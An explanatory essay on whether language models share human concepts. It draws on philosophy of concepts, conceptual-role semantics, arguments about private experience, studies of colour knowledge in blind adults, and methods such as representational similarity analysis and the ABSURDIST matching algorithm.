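# Testing whether a language-using system shares our concepts, and what the result says about understanding in AI

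## What it means for two speakers to share a concept

Sharing a concept allows one speaker to understand a word as another uses it. People ordinarily take for granted that they share concepts with each other, but specialists disagree about whether they may assume the same of a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey, about half of the researchers in natural language processing (the part of computer science that deals with human language) agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Models have changed a great deal since then, but part of the disagreement is about what understanding would be, which a better model does not settle.

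The problem of telling whether two speakers share a concept already arises between people. Suppose Ana and Ben are sorting tomatoes and both use the word "red". To find out whether they mean the same by it, Ana can watch which tomatoes Ben puts in the red crate. She can ask him whether a red thing could also be green all over, whether red is more like orange or blue, and what he infers from a tomato's being red. She has good reason to think they mean the same if his answers agree with hers, and reason to doubt it if he calls both ripe and unripe tomatoes "red". But she cannot check how the tomatoes look to him, and philosophers have long imagined two people who talk alike even though their colour experiences are swapped.

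Some of Ana's evidence is therefore relational: it concerns how Ben's meanings relate to one another, such as what he infers from what and which things he judges similar. What he says and does, including where he puts the tomatoes, is behavioural evidence. The two overlap, since Ben mostly reveals what he finds similar by saying so.

### Reference, cognitive significance and conception

A concept is what a thinker uses to think about a kind, a property or a thing, and what a word such as "red" expresses. The philosophers Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts. Like building blocks, concepts can be recombined, so anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. Many theorists count something as a concept only if it can be recombined in this way, according to Shea's (2024) encyclopedia entry, also titled *Concepts*.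 Being able to tell things apart is not enough to have concepts of them. English speakers, for example, hear /r/ and /l/ as different categories of sound, and they can do so without being able to think about either sound. By the same standard, a machine that could sort red tomatoes from green ones but do nothing else with the difference would lack the concept of red.

Ana's concept could differ from Ben's in its reference, in its cognitive significance, or in the conception that goes with it.

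The reference of a word or concept is the things in the world that it correctly applies to. Ana's and Ben's concepts have the same reference if both correctly apply to the red things and to nothing else. People sometimes misapply their own concepts. If Ben puts a brown tomato into the red crate in bad light, he has made a mistake about the tomato, and his concept still refers only to red things. A single disagreement therefore shows little. If he does the same in daylight and keeps doing it after Ana corrects him, she should begin to suspect that he means something else, though it is hard to say exactly how many such cases that should take.

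Cognitive significance concerns how a concept presents its object to the thinker. Two concepts have the same cognitive significance when it is obvious to the thinker, and not open to question, that they refer to the same thing. Shea's example is the Babylonian astronomers, who had one concept for a star they saw in the morning and another for a star they saw in the evening, without realising that both were the planet Venus. The two concepts had the same reference but different cognitive significance, so it took a discovery to connect them. The definition applies primarily to concepts in one person's mind, and extending it to two people takes some care, but the philosopher Brian Loar described a case in which it clearly matters. Two people are watching a man on television and have not noticed that he is the man they see on the train every morning. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the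 man on television, and the other thinks the remark is about the man on the train. They have misunderstood each other even though both are thinking of the same man.

A conception is the set of beliefs and examples that one thinker connects with a concept. Ben's conception of red may include tomatoes, fire engines and his football team's shirts, while a physicist's also includes wavelengths. Shea recounts how experiments suggested that conceptions mix typical features, remembered examples and scraps of theory, rather than centring on a definition as psychologists had once hoped. People draw on different parts of this mixture on different occasions. Theory can outweigh appearance. For example, children reliably say that an animal born a skunk remains a skunk even if it comes to look and behave like a cat.

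Two speakers can share a concept even if their conceptions differ; otherwise almost nobody would share any concepts. A scholar who has studied the philosopher Leibniz for decades has a very different conception of him from someone who remembers only his name and that he wore a wig. Yet when the scholar says that Leibniz built a calculating machine, the other person understands and learns a fact about the right man. The scholar has something to tell because their conceptions differ, and referring to the same man is enough for the other person to learn it.

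Two people can share a concept even when one of them has a wrong conception of it. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a patient thinks that arthritis can occur outside the joints, and a doctor corrects the patient. The correction makes sense only if both are talking about the same disease. Examples like this have persuaded many philosophers that whether people share a concept depends partly on things outside their heads. In *Concepts*, Rey (1998) describes a view on which people have the concept of water because they interact in certain ways with H2O and defer to experts in defining it.

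Theorists disagree about how much two speakers' conceptions can differ before they fail to understand each other. Shea notes that some think successful communication requires the same referent and some shared conceptions, the ones relevant at the time. A useful definition has to allow for this, so two speakers share a concept when their concepts are close enough in reference and use for each to understand the other's word.

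Understanding a language requires sharing concepts in this sense. Someone without the concept of a rash could hear "I have a rash", repeat it perfectly and look concerned, but still not know what the speaker was complaining of. But shared concepts are not enough. "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" express the same concepts, and a listener needs grammar to tell them apart. A listener must also work out what a speaker is using a sentence to do. A passenger who says "It's red" to a driver is warning about a traffic light, and "red hair" covers shades that neither Ana nor Ben would put in the red crate. A listener can therefore have the concept of red and still miss the point, so a failed conversation is weak evidence of a missing concept unless the tester can rule out problems with grammar and context.

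### Conceptual role

The relations that Ana asks Ben about make up what philosophers call a concept's conceptual role, which is its place in a network of inferences, similarities and uses. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, describes it as the role of a representation in the cognitive life of an agent, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. He includes the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances as well as its actual effects, and he excludes effects unrelated to meaning, such as any benefit of happy thoughts to the immune system.

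Physics supplies the standard illustration. Newton's second law is

F = m × a

where F is the force on a body, m its mass and a its acceleration. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill, who take up Block's approach, point out that the equation is not exactly a definition of any of its three terms (Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*). It relates them to one another. A student who knows that a trolley of 2 kilograms is accelerating at 3 metres per second squared can work out that the force on it is 6 newtons, and that the same force would give a trolley of 4 kilograms half the acceleration. Block's observation about such terms is that nobody learns them from definitions outside the circle, because there are none. Students learn them together, by solving problems.

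A difference in role can show up in the same way. A second student might get every exercise about trolleys right but expect a trolley's mass to drop to a sixth on the Moon. For him, the word "mass" has at least part of the role that "weight" has for his teacher. The teacher can find this out by asking him about the Moon, without any access to his experience.

Everyday words have roles too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of "vixen", whose role lets us infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". The role of "red" includes the inference from "red" to "coloured", the judgement that red is nearer to orange than to blue, and facts about how red mixes with other colours. The researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is* (2024) suggested that a language model, which has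 no eyes, might capture colours through relations like these, such as the fact that blue and red make purple.

The idea of sharing a concept faces a problem that philosophers call holism. If every inference a person would draw is part of a concept's role, then any difference in belief changes the role, and no two people ever mean quite the same thing by any word. Block mentions several ways out. One is to count only some inferences as fixing the meaning, which requires a principled way to choose them. Another is to require only that meanings be similar enough, not identical, which may be all we need to compare people. The definition of sharing given above takes the second approach.

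The other difficulty is deciding where a role ends. On what Block calls the "short-arm" reading, roles stop at the skin, and a separate factor has to account for reference. On the "long-arm" reading, roles extend into the world, so Ben's handling of actual tomatoes is part of the role of his concept. A system could match a human closely on the short-arm reading and poorly on the long-arm one, so a claim that it "has the right conceptual role" is unclear until we know which reading is meant.

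### What a language model is

A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers turn one into a language model. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next:

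P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for instance, the most probable next token should be "be". In pretraining, the network's weights are adjusted repeatedly, often over trillions of words, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting system continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of prompts with good responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers. This stage is called posttraining. Many current models also take in images or operate other software.

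Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. A word starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so that "red" in "red wine" and "red" in "the company is in the red" end up with different vectors. Researchers can measure how far apart two vectors lie and in which direction they differ. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) uses such differences, which it calls moves. For example, the move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C. The study found that language models' vectors encode relational patterns of this sort across quite distant subjects. A model thus contains a structure that researchers can compare with the structure of human judgements, whatever the model's structure turns out to mean.

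The fact that a system learned to predict tokens does not show that predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call assuming otherwise the "redescription fallacy". This assumption overlooks posttraining, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Piantadosi and Hill likewise argue that one cannot determine a model's meanings from its architecture, data or objective, and must instead examine how its internal states relate to each other. Their point is fair, but it does not establish that the states have the right relations. Millière and Buckner think it is unclear whether statistical correlations learned from text amount to the inferential roles that Block had in mind or only simulate them.

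### An evidential claim and a constitutive claim

Ana relied on the relations among Ben's meanings and on his behaviour. People can easily confuse two quite different claims about her position.

The evidential claim is that people can test whether they share a meaning only through the relations among meanings and the links between meanings and behaviour. The constitutive claim is that sharing a meaning is nothing more than a sufficient match in those relations and links.

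The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents conceptual role semantics as a constitutive view, on which having the concept of a vixen just is being prepared to make the inferences about foxes and mammals. Piantadosi and Hill come close to this view when they describe relations between concepts as "the essential, defining, aspects of meaning", although they allow reference as an optional part of a concept's role. The American philosopher W. V. Quine held a constitutive view based on behaviour. As George (2004) explains it in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, Quine held that the observable use of language constitutes meanings rather than being guided by them.

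The evidential claim does not entail the constitutive one. Palaeontologists can learn about dinosaurs only from fossils and other traces, but it doesn't follow that dinosaurs were collections of traces. The inference needs a further premise, roughly what George calls "publicity", the thesis that all facts relevant to determining meaning are observable. Quine accepted publicity, perhaps rightly, since words may well differ from dinosaurs in this respect, but it needs its own argument.

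A critic can therefore accept every result about a model's relations and still not conclude that it shares our concepts. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that even if a model approximates human conceptual roles at a formal level, its internal states need not have the semantic properties of human concepts, because human conceptual roles rest on sensorimotor experience and normative practices. A defender of the constitutive claim will ask what difference this experience and these practices make. If they change how people apply words or what they infer, the difference belongs to the relations and behaviour, and a good enough test should detect it. Otherwise, the critic must explain why they are part of meaning.

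Suppose a model's inferences about red, its judgements of similarity and its sorting of photographs matched Ana's as closely as Ben's do. Someone who accepts only the evidential claim would say that the model had passed the one kind of test available but might still not mean what Ana means. Someone who accepts the constitutive claim would say that there was no further question about whether it did. A clear and lasting mismatch would count against the model on either view.

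## Why inner experience cannot serve as the test

One might think that Ana's evidence about Ben has a gap in it, because she cannot check how tomatoes look to him, and that a glimpse of his experience would finally settle whether they mean the same by "red". Several philosophers have argued that nothing is missing, because people never rely on one another's experience to establish that they share a meaning. Their reasoning comes to this:

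1. People learn words, and correct each other's use of them, by means of things that more than one person can observe.
2. Nobody can place an experience of her own beside another person's and compare the two.
3. Suppose that two people's experiences differ, but that the difference changes neither how their meanings relate to one another nor anything they do. Then no teacher, listener or tester could detect it, and neither could the two people themselves.
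4. Something that nobody can detect cannot help anyone to establish that two people share a meaning.
5. So a difference in experience that changes no relation and no behaviour can play no part in establishing that a meaning is shared.

A father teaches his child "red" by holding up a tomato and saying the word. When she later calls a lime red, he tells her that limes are green. He can see the lime and hear what she says about it, but he never corrects how it looks to her, because he doesn't know whether it looks the same to her as it does to him. She learns words for sensations in much the same way. Adults teach her "hurt" when they see her fall over and cry.

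Brain scans do not avoid the problem of comparing experiences, because researchers must rely on people's reports to learn which brain states go with which experiences. Suppose a scan showed that Ana's and Ben's brains respond alike to tomatoes. If Ben would have given the same reports with a different experience, researchers cannot use the scan to rule out that his experience differs from Ana's.

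The conclusion covers only differences that have no observable effect. If Ben were colour-blind, Ana would probably find out when he tried to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. The conclusion is also about evidence, so it supports the evidential claim but leaves the constitutive one open.

### Where the argument comes from

The worry about Ben's experience is at least as old as John Locke, who supposed in 1690 that a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another. Both men would still use colour words in the same way, because each had learned them from things everyone could see. Philosophers now call this the inverted spectrum.

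Human colours are not arranged symmetrically, which makes a perfectly hidden swap harder to imagine. Dark blue still looks blue, whereas dark yellow looks brown or olive. If Ben saw blue things as Ana sees yellow ones, he might find it odd that people use one word for a navy jumper and a pale blue one. The philosopher C. L. Hardin used asymmetries like this to argue that a swap would show up in what people say. Others reply that some possible creature could have a symmetrical set of colours. Ana does not need to settle this dispute, because only a swap that shows up publicly would give her any evidence.

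Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known version of the argument in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Suppose everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only by looking into their own. The boxes might all contain different things, and some might be empty. Wittgenstein reasoned that if the word "beetle" still has a use among these people, it does not name whatever is in the box, because the contents make no difference to how anyone uses the word.

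Wittgenstein's remarks on private language concern a language that only its speaker could understand. Suppose someone writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and some days later he has a sensation that seems to him to be S again. Wittgenstein objected that nothing distinguishes the diarist's being right from his merely thinking he is right, so there is no such thing as using the sign correctly. The philosopher A. J. Ayer replied that public checks also end with somebody recognising something, such as the figure on a dial, and that if recognition is good enough there, it should be good enough for the diary. The numbered argument concerns whether two people can establish that they share a meaning, so it does not depend on who was right. One person might conceivably have a meaning that nobody else could ever confirm.

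Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of philosophers, had made a similar distinction in lectures in London in 1932. He held that people can communicate structure, the relations in which things stand, but not content, the quality that stands in those relations. Ana can tell Ben that orange lies between red and yellow, but she cannot convey in words how orange looks. It seems to follow that a person born blind could understand everything that a sentence about colour communicates. But if "structure" means only the relations among colours, Schlick's distinction leaves out some of what Ana can do, such as pick up a tomato and point to it.

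*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) presents a recent version of this argument, drawing on Wittgenstein to ask when it makes sense to call an unfamiliar creature or machine conscious. Shanahan notes that Wittgenstein did not deny that sensations exist, and called a sensation "not a something, but not a nothing either". He argues that words for experience have meaning only in so far as they relate to what is public, which for him includes both behaviour and the mechanisms behind it. His example is the octopus, which the British Parliament recognised as sentient in 2022, after a report found that octopuses showed seven of eight neurological and behavioural signs of sentience. Opinion shifted because people had learned about the animals' nervous systems and watched their behaviour, without having to find out from the inside what it was like to be an octopus.

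Including mechanisms makes the test stricter. Suppose two programs give the same answers to a hundred sums, but one calculates them and the other looks them up in a list. Their answers alone would not distinguish them, but an engineer who inspected the programs could tell them apart and predict which would fail on a new sum. So the conclusion should cover only differences in experience that change no relation, behaviour or mechanism. Public evidence can also count against a machine. Shanahan himself thinks that a program limited to exchanging text cannot check its words against the world, and so does not have beliefs in the fullest sense.

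### The charge of verificationism

Critics suspect that the argument from public evidence depends on verificationism, the doctrine that a statement about the world has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Schlick defended this doctrine, but most philosophers have since abandoned it. There can be a fact even where there is no test for it. For example, Julius Caesar had some number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, though nobody will ever find out how many. Shanahan quotes two philosophers with comparable views about minds. Thomas Nagel, reflecting on what it is like to be a bat, concluded that there are facts that no human language can express. David Chalmers wrote that even if we knew everything physical about other creatures, we would not know for certain that they were conscious.

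The numbered argument is compatible with both views. It is about what people can use to establish a shared meaning, and someone who agrees with Chalmers can accept every step.

Shanahan goes further and writes that, to the extent that people come to agree about whether a strange creature is conscious, their agreement is all there is to the truth of the matter. This claim needs defending, and he argues that words such as "conscious" get their meaning from public use, so they cannot state a fact that lies beyond all public use. A follower of Nagel will reply that this assumes what it was supposed to prove, and it is hard to see what could change either side's mind.

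The critic has a better point about the difference between people and machines. Ana cannot inspect Ben's experience, but she has good reason to think it resembles hers, because he has eyes and a brain like hers. She has no such reason with a language model. Masi (2024) reasons similarly in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, where he says he is aware that he is conscious and sees no reason to doubt that human beings like him are conscious too.

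This is a real difference between Ben and a model, but Ana's reason rests on Ben's eyes and brain, which others can examine. Her guess about his experience also carries little weight when she judges what he means. Colour-blind people confuse some colours that others tell apart, but Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023) report in *Consensus Paper* that colour-blind people name and identify colours well. If Ana learned that Ben was colour-blind, she would have to revise her guess about how tomatoes look to him. But if he went on using "red" as competently as before, she would have no reason to think he had meant something else by it all along.

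### Concepts that may require experience

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white screen. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. He concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, though he later gave up that conclusion. A smaller conclusion matters for the question of shared concepts, which is that there may be concepts Mary could not have had in the room. Philosophers use the term "phenomenal concept" for a concept of an experience that a person gets by having that experience.

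If there are phenomenal concepts, a speaker who has never experienced anything has none of them. But it does not follow that Mary lacked the concept of red, which is a concept of a property that tomatoes have. In the room, she could use the word "red" to refer to red things and say which colours red resembles. If a colleague thought ripe limes were red, she could correct him, and they would understand each other.

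The phrase "what red looks like" is a harder case. In the room, Mary could use it to refer to the experience other people have when they see tomatoes. After her release, she can also think of that experience as the one she is having now. Her old and new concepts have the same reference but differ in cognitive significance, like the Babylonians' two concepts of Venus. If sharing a concept required the same cognitive significance, Mary would not have shared this one with people outside while she was in the room, but she probably did if sharing requires only enough common ground for them to understand each other.

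The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow proposed that what Mary gains is a set of abilities: to recognise red things by looking, to imagine red and to remember seeing it. If they are right, a colleague could test at least part of her gain by asking her to pick out the tomato without her instruments. Many philosophers think that she also gains knowledge of a fact, or at least a new way of thinking about one, and a sorting task would not reveal that directly.

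The objection has more force for some words than for others. Experience hardly comes into the meaning of "seven". It matters more to the meaning of "red", although a tomato stays red when nobody is looking at it. "Itch" mostly refers to the experience itself. Evidence that a system shares our concept of red is therefore only weak evidence that it shares our concept of an itch.

### Experience as the root of meaning

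Masi's own thesis is more general. He distinguishes "operational" competence with meaning, which a machine can have, from intrinsically grounded meaning, which he thinks plausibly requires conscious experience. He illustrates this with the drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces. The ink is the same either way, so the meaning must come from a mind rather than from the ink. He makes the same point about words and bits, and cites the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for Chinese symbols without understanding them.

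The drawing shows that marks on paper mean nothing without someone to interpret them, but not what interpreting consists of. A person who switches from seeing the vase to seeing the faces also begins to say different things about the drawing, such as where the noses are. Someone who thinks that meaning lies in use can point to these changes, and Masi can say that they are only outward signs of a change in experience, so the example fits both accounts.

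Even if Masi is right that Ben must have some experience to mean anything, his thesis does not give Ana a test, because she cannot observe Ben's experience. She would still have to judge from his body, his brain and what he does.

The claim that understanding "red" requires experience of red is also very different from the claim that understanding any word requires experience of some kind. Researchers can test the claim about red, because many fluent speakers have never seen a colour.

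### Sight words and colour words in people born blind

Locke thought that no explanation would give a blind person an understanding of colour. A blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might call them yellow but think the word meant their texture. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny, quoted by the National Eye Institute (2021), described a common version of this intuition, that a blind person could memorise such facts but would still lack a deeper understanding of colour. She and her colleagues have spent years testing this idea.

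In a 2019 study by Bedny and colleagues, blind and sighted adults rated how similar pairs of words were in meaning, including verbs about sight such as "stare", "peek", "sparkle" and "glimmer". Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, describe the two groups' ratings as extremely similar. They explain that the result is weaker than it looks because the ratings mostly reflected how intense and how steady the event was, which a person can also hear or feel. Staring also takes muscular effort, and things that glimmer are usually smooth, so blind people may have learned these verbs by connecting them with experiences they do have.

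Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, looked for such a connection between seeing and the hands. They asked 25 people blind from early life and 25 sighted people to memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", sometimes with their hands behind their backs. Both groups remembered the "take" phrases less well in that position. If blind people "see" things by handling them, they should have remembered the "see" phrases less well too. Posture affected memory for those phrases only in the blind group, who remembered them better with their hands behind their backs. The result suggests that the verb has some link with the body for blind people, but because it is the opposite of the prediction, it needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

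Blind and sighted people also gave similar answers when asked about vision in a different way. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 people blind from early life and 17 sighted people to rate 100 Dutch nouns from 0 to 5 for how strongly people experience each thing through various senses. Vision ratings averaged 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, a difference that could easily be chance. Blind participants rated touch higher, at 3.35 against 2.74. Because the question was about people in general, the vision ratings show that blind participants know how strongly others experience things through sight, but not that vision plays any part in how blind people themselves think of an apple.

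Colour is a better test, because nobody can hear or touch it. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like green, and they understand much about why things have the colours they do. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared twenty blind and twenty sighted adults. The blind adults were less likely to know the usual colour of a particular object, but both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two cars. Merely memorising "bananas are yellow" would give a person no basis for that judgement about cars.

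Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours 60 objects were likely to have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 2025). The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, but having many colours suited the purpose of only one object in each pair. Individual blind participants' answers correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, and those of other sighted participants at 0.72, where 1 means that two sets of answers rank the objects identically and 0 means that they are unrelated. One blind and one sighted participant agreed about the fairy-tale book for different reasons. The blind participant explained that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention, while the sighted one said that the ones at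 home were colourful.

### Where blind and sighted people differ

In a 2007 experiment by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately. But Speed and colleagues report that blind participants did not use colour when they sorted the same items into groups. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) summarises Connolly's work and reports that blind and sighted people's similarity judgements for common objects correlated above 0.88, but that blind people took colour into account less, even those who correctly said that bananas are yellow. A tester who only asked people to name colours would miss this difference between knowing a fact about colour and relying on it.

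Kim, Elli and Bedny found larger differences with animals. They gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print, to sort by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They then compared how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. The correlation between the groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put pigs with flamingos because both are pink, and polar bears with swans because both are white. Blind people formed no such colour groups and agreed little with one another.

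Colour was the hardest part of an animal's appearance for blind people to learn, even though sighted people describe colour far more consistently than shape. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly work out how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is, rather than by remembering what sighted people tell them. If you know that a robin is a bird, you can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, suggested in reply that colour is hard to learn because what sighted people say is a poor guide to the colours of animals. It may also matter that people rarely need to know the colour of a pig, whereas they use the colour of a banana to judge whether to eat it.

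Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early life also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, used parents' reports to compare 36 blind children with 72 sighted children with vocabularies of the same size. The blind children were less likely to say highly visual words such as "blue" and "see". Sight seems to help children start using these words, even if people can learn them without it.

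Brain imaging has shown another difference between sighted and blind people. In two studies that Ostarek and Bottini review, similar colours produced similar activity in a colour-processing area of the visual cortex, but only in sighted people. In blind people the similarities appeared in areas associated with language and abstract knowledge. On Shanahan's view this counts as public evidence, because it concerns mechanism. But we can learn little about meaning from it without an explanation of why it should matter where in the brain a person stores the fact that red is like orange.

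### A speaker who has never experienced colour

These studies are strong evidence that someone can share the concept of red without having seen red. A blind woman can follow a conversation about red peppers, draw the right conclusions from it, and tell when someone has said something silly. She cannot pick out the peppers by looking, but she can ask somebody or use a phone that names colours, and she accepts correction as Burge's patient did about arthritis. Her conception of red differs from a sighted person's, and she relies less on colour when grouping things, but the two can still understand each other when they use the word. She may, however, lack the phenomenal concept that Mary acquired when she left the room.

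The differences also fit the argument from public evidence. Researchers found the effects of a lifetime without colour experience in card-sorting results, parents' reports and brain scans.

The studies do not show that a speaker with no experience of any kind could share the concept too. Blind people hear, touch, taste and smell, so they feel the warmth of the sun and know what it is to perceive something. They handle the bananas that other people call yellow. They also live among people who care whether a shirt matches a pair of trousers, and who will tell them when it doesn't. Any of this might help them understand "red". The studies therefore count against the claim that understanding "red" requires experience of red, but not against Masi's more general claim.

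Hauptman and colleagues came closer to testing a speaker without any senses when they gave their questions about objects to a text-only version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Like people, it assigned more colours to objects when colour serves their purpose, and its answers correlated at 0.5 on average with those of both blind and sighted participants. People agreed with one another more than with the model, which gave far too high a number of colours for scrapbooking tape. But it knew stock facts about colour better than many blind people do. It produced "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, whereas in earlier work only half of the blind participants had called bananas yellow. If naming the right colours were the test of having colour concepts, a model that had never received an image would have passed more easily than many blind adults. Masi could accept all these results and say that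 the model had only operational competence. He could say the same of a model with perfect scores, so better scores could not settle his disagreement with someone who credits the model with understanding.

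## Comparing two systems of meaning by their internal relations

Ana asked Ben whether red is more like orange or more like blue. If she asked him how different the colours are in every pair from a long list, she could record his answers as a table of numbers and compare it with her own. Such a table, called a dissimilarity matrix, shows how different the items in each pair are for a given speaker or model.

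Researchers compare two speakers, or a speaker and a model, in four steps:

1. They choose the items, which may be colours, objects or words.
2. They collect judgements about pairs of items. A person might look at two colours and rate the difference between them from 0 to 7. Researchers can put the same question to a model in a prompt, or they can measure how far apart the model's vectors for the two items lie.
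3. They enter the judgements in a dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column for each item.
4. They compare this matrix with the other speaker's.

A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 items make 6 pairs and 93 make 4,278. Few people would rate thousands of pairs, so researchers often combine the ratings of many people. The matrix then describes the group rather than any one member. The choice of items also limits what a comparison can show. If Ana chose only a tomato, a fire engine and a lime, she would learn whether Ben separates red from green, but not how he tells scarlet from crimson.

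### Paired labels and unsupervised matching

The simplest way to compare two matrices is to correlate them, a method neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis. Ana matches her number for red and orange with Ben's, does the same for every other pair, and calculates how well the two lists agree. A rank correlation of 1 means that the pairs have the same order in both lists, from most alike to most different.

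When Ana compares the numbers side by side in this way, she already assumes that Ben's "red" corresponds to her "red", which is what she wanted to find out. Unsupervised matching avoids this assumption by pairing the items of two systems using only the relations within each system. The researcher looks at the labels only afterwards, to count how many items were paired correctly.

Suppose Ana has four words for the temperature of water: "icy" (A), "cold" (B), "warm" (C) and "hot" (D). She places them on a line at 0, 1, 4 and 6, so A and B are 1 apart and A and C are 4 apart. Another speaker has four temperature words, W, X, Y and Z, which Ana has never heard. He tells her only the distance he assigns to each pair. To test a way of matching his words to hers, she subtracts his distance from hers for each of the six pairs, squares each difference and adds up the squares.

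| Ana's distance | A=W, B=X, C=Y, D=Z | Squared difference | A=Z, B=Y, C=X, D=W | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB: 1 | WX: 1.2 | 0.04 | ZY: 2.1 | 1.21 |
| AC: 4 | WY: 3.8 | 0.04 | ZX: 5.2 | 1.44 |
| AD: 6 | WZ: 6.1 | 0.01 | ZW: 6.1 | 0.01 |
| BC: 3 | XY: 2.7 | 0.09 | YX: 2.7 | 0.09 |
| BD: 5 | XZ: 5.2 | 0.04 | YW: 3.8 | 1.44 |
| CD: 2 | YZ: 2.1 | 0.01 | XW: 1.2 | 0.64 |
| **Total** | | **0.23** | | **4.83** |

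The right pairing has a mismatch of 0.23, the lowest of the 24 possible pairings. The next lowest, which swaps only "icy" and "cold", has a mismatch of 4.23, and the reversed pairing, which takes his word for "icy" to mean "hot", has a mismatch of 4.83. The right pairing fits much better than the others even though the two speakers never agree exactly on a distance. This is partly because the words are unevenly spaced. With even spacing, the reversed pairing would fit about as well.

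The correlations are much less decisive. Under the right pairing, both speakers put the six distances in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Under the reversed pairing it is still 0.89, because four of the six distances move by one place in the order and the other two do not move. If Ana had known only this second figure, she might well have concluded that she had the right translation.

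### How a computer finds the pairing

Ana could check 24 pairings by hand, but n items have n! pairings, or n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Ten items have more than three million pairings, and for 93 items the number has 145 digits, so a computer needs a way to find a good pairing without trying them all.

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, described ABSURDIST, a program for making this comparison. They wrote it to answer a version of the problem of holism. In their example, Joan believes mushrooms grow from spores and John believes they grow from seeds. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that calling their concepts of a mushroom similar because they share most of their other beliefs about mushrooms only moves the problem, since we would then have to explain what makes those other beliefs the same.

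Goldstone and Rogosky replied that Joan's and John's concepts can correspond without being identical. A concept of John's corresponds to whichever of Joan's has the equivalent place in her system. Correspondence therefore requires more than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may be quite similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two do not correspond, because his concept of a crocodile is a better match for hers.

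ABSURDIST keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every possible pair made up of one item from each system. The scores all start near 0.5. In each round, the program raises or lowers the score of a pair according to

N = αE + βR − χI

where E is any outside evidence that the two items correspond, R is the support from relations within the two systems, and I is competition from other possible partners. The Greek letters set how much each part counts. To test what relations can do alone, Goldstone and Rogosky set α to 0.

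The program works out R by comparing distances. Suppose that Joan's "mushroom" is about as far from her "tree" as John's "mushroom" is from his "tree". This supports pairing the two mushrooms, and the support is stronger when the current score for pairing the two trees is higher. The program calculates the similarity between a distance d in one system and a distance d′ in the other as e^(−|d − d′|), which is 1 when the distances are equal and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. It updates these pairing scores over thousands of rounds, then accepts the pairs that score above 0.55.

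Goldstone and Rogosky tested ABSURDIST on sets of random points and slightly displaced copies of them. At one small displacement, the program paired every point correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three points, 74% of those with five, and 92% of those with fifteen. Adding points can cause more confusion, but each extra point also gives every other point another distance by which to identify it, and for small displacements this mattered more.

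These conditions were easy in one respect, because copying the points guaranteed that a right answer existed. Goldstone and Rogosky also warned that the program would not show what either person's concept refers to. It could use a bilingual speaker's similarity ratings to pair "Katze" with "cat" without containing anything that connects either word to cats.

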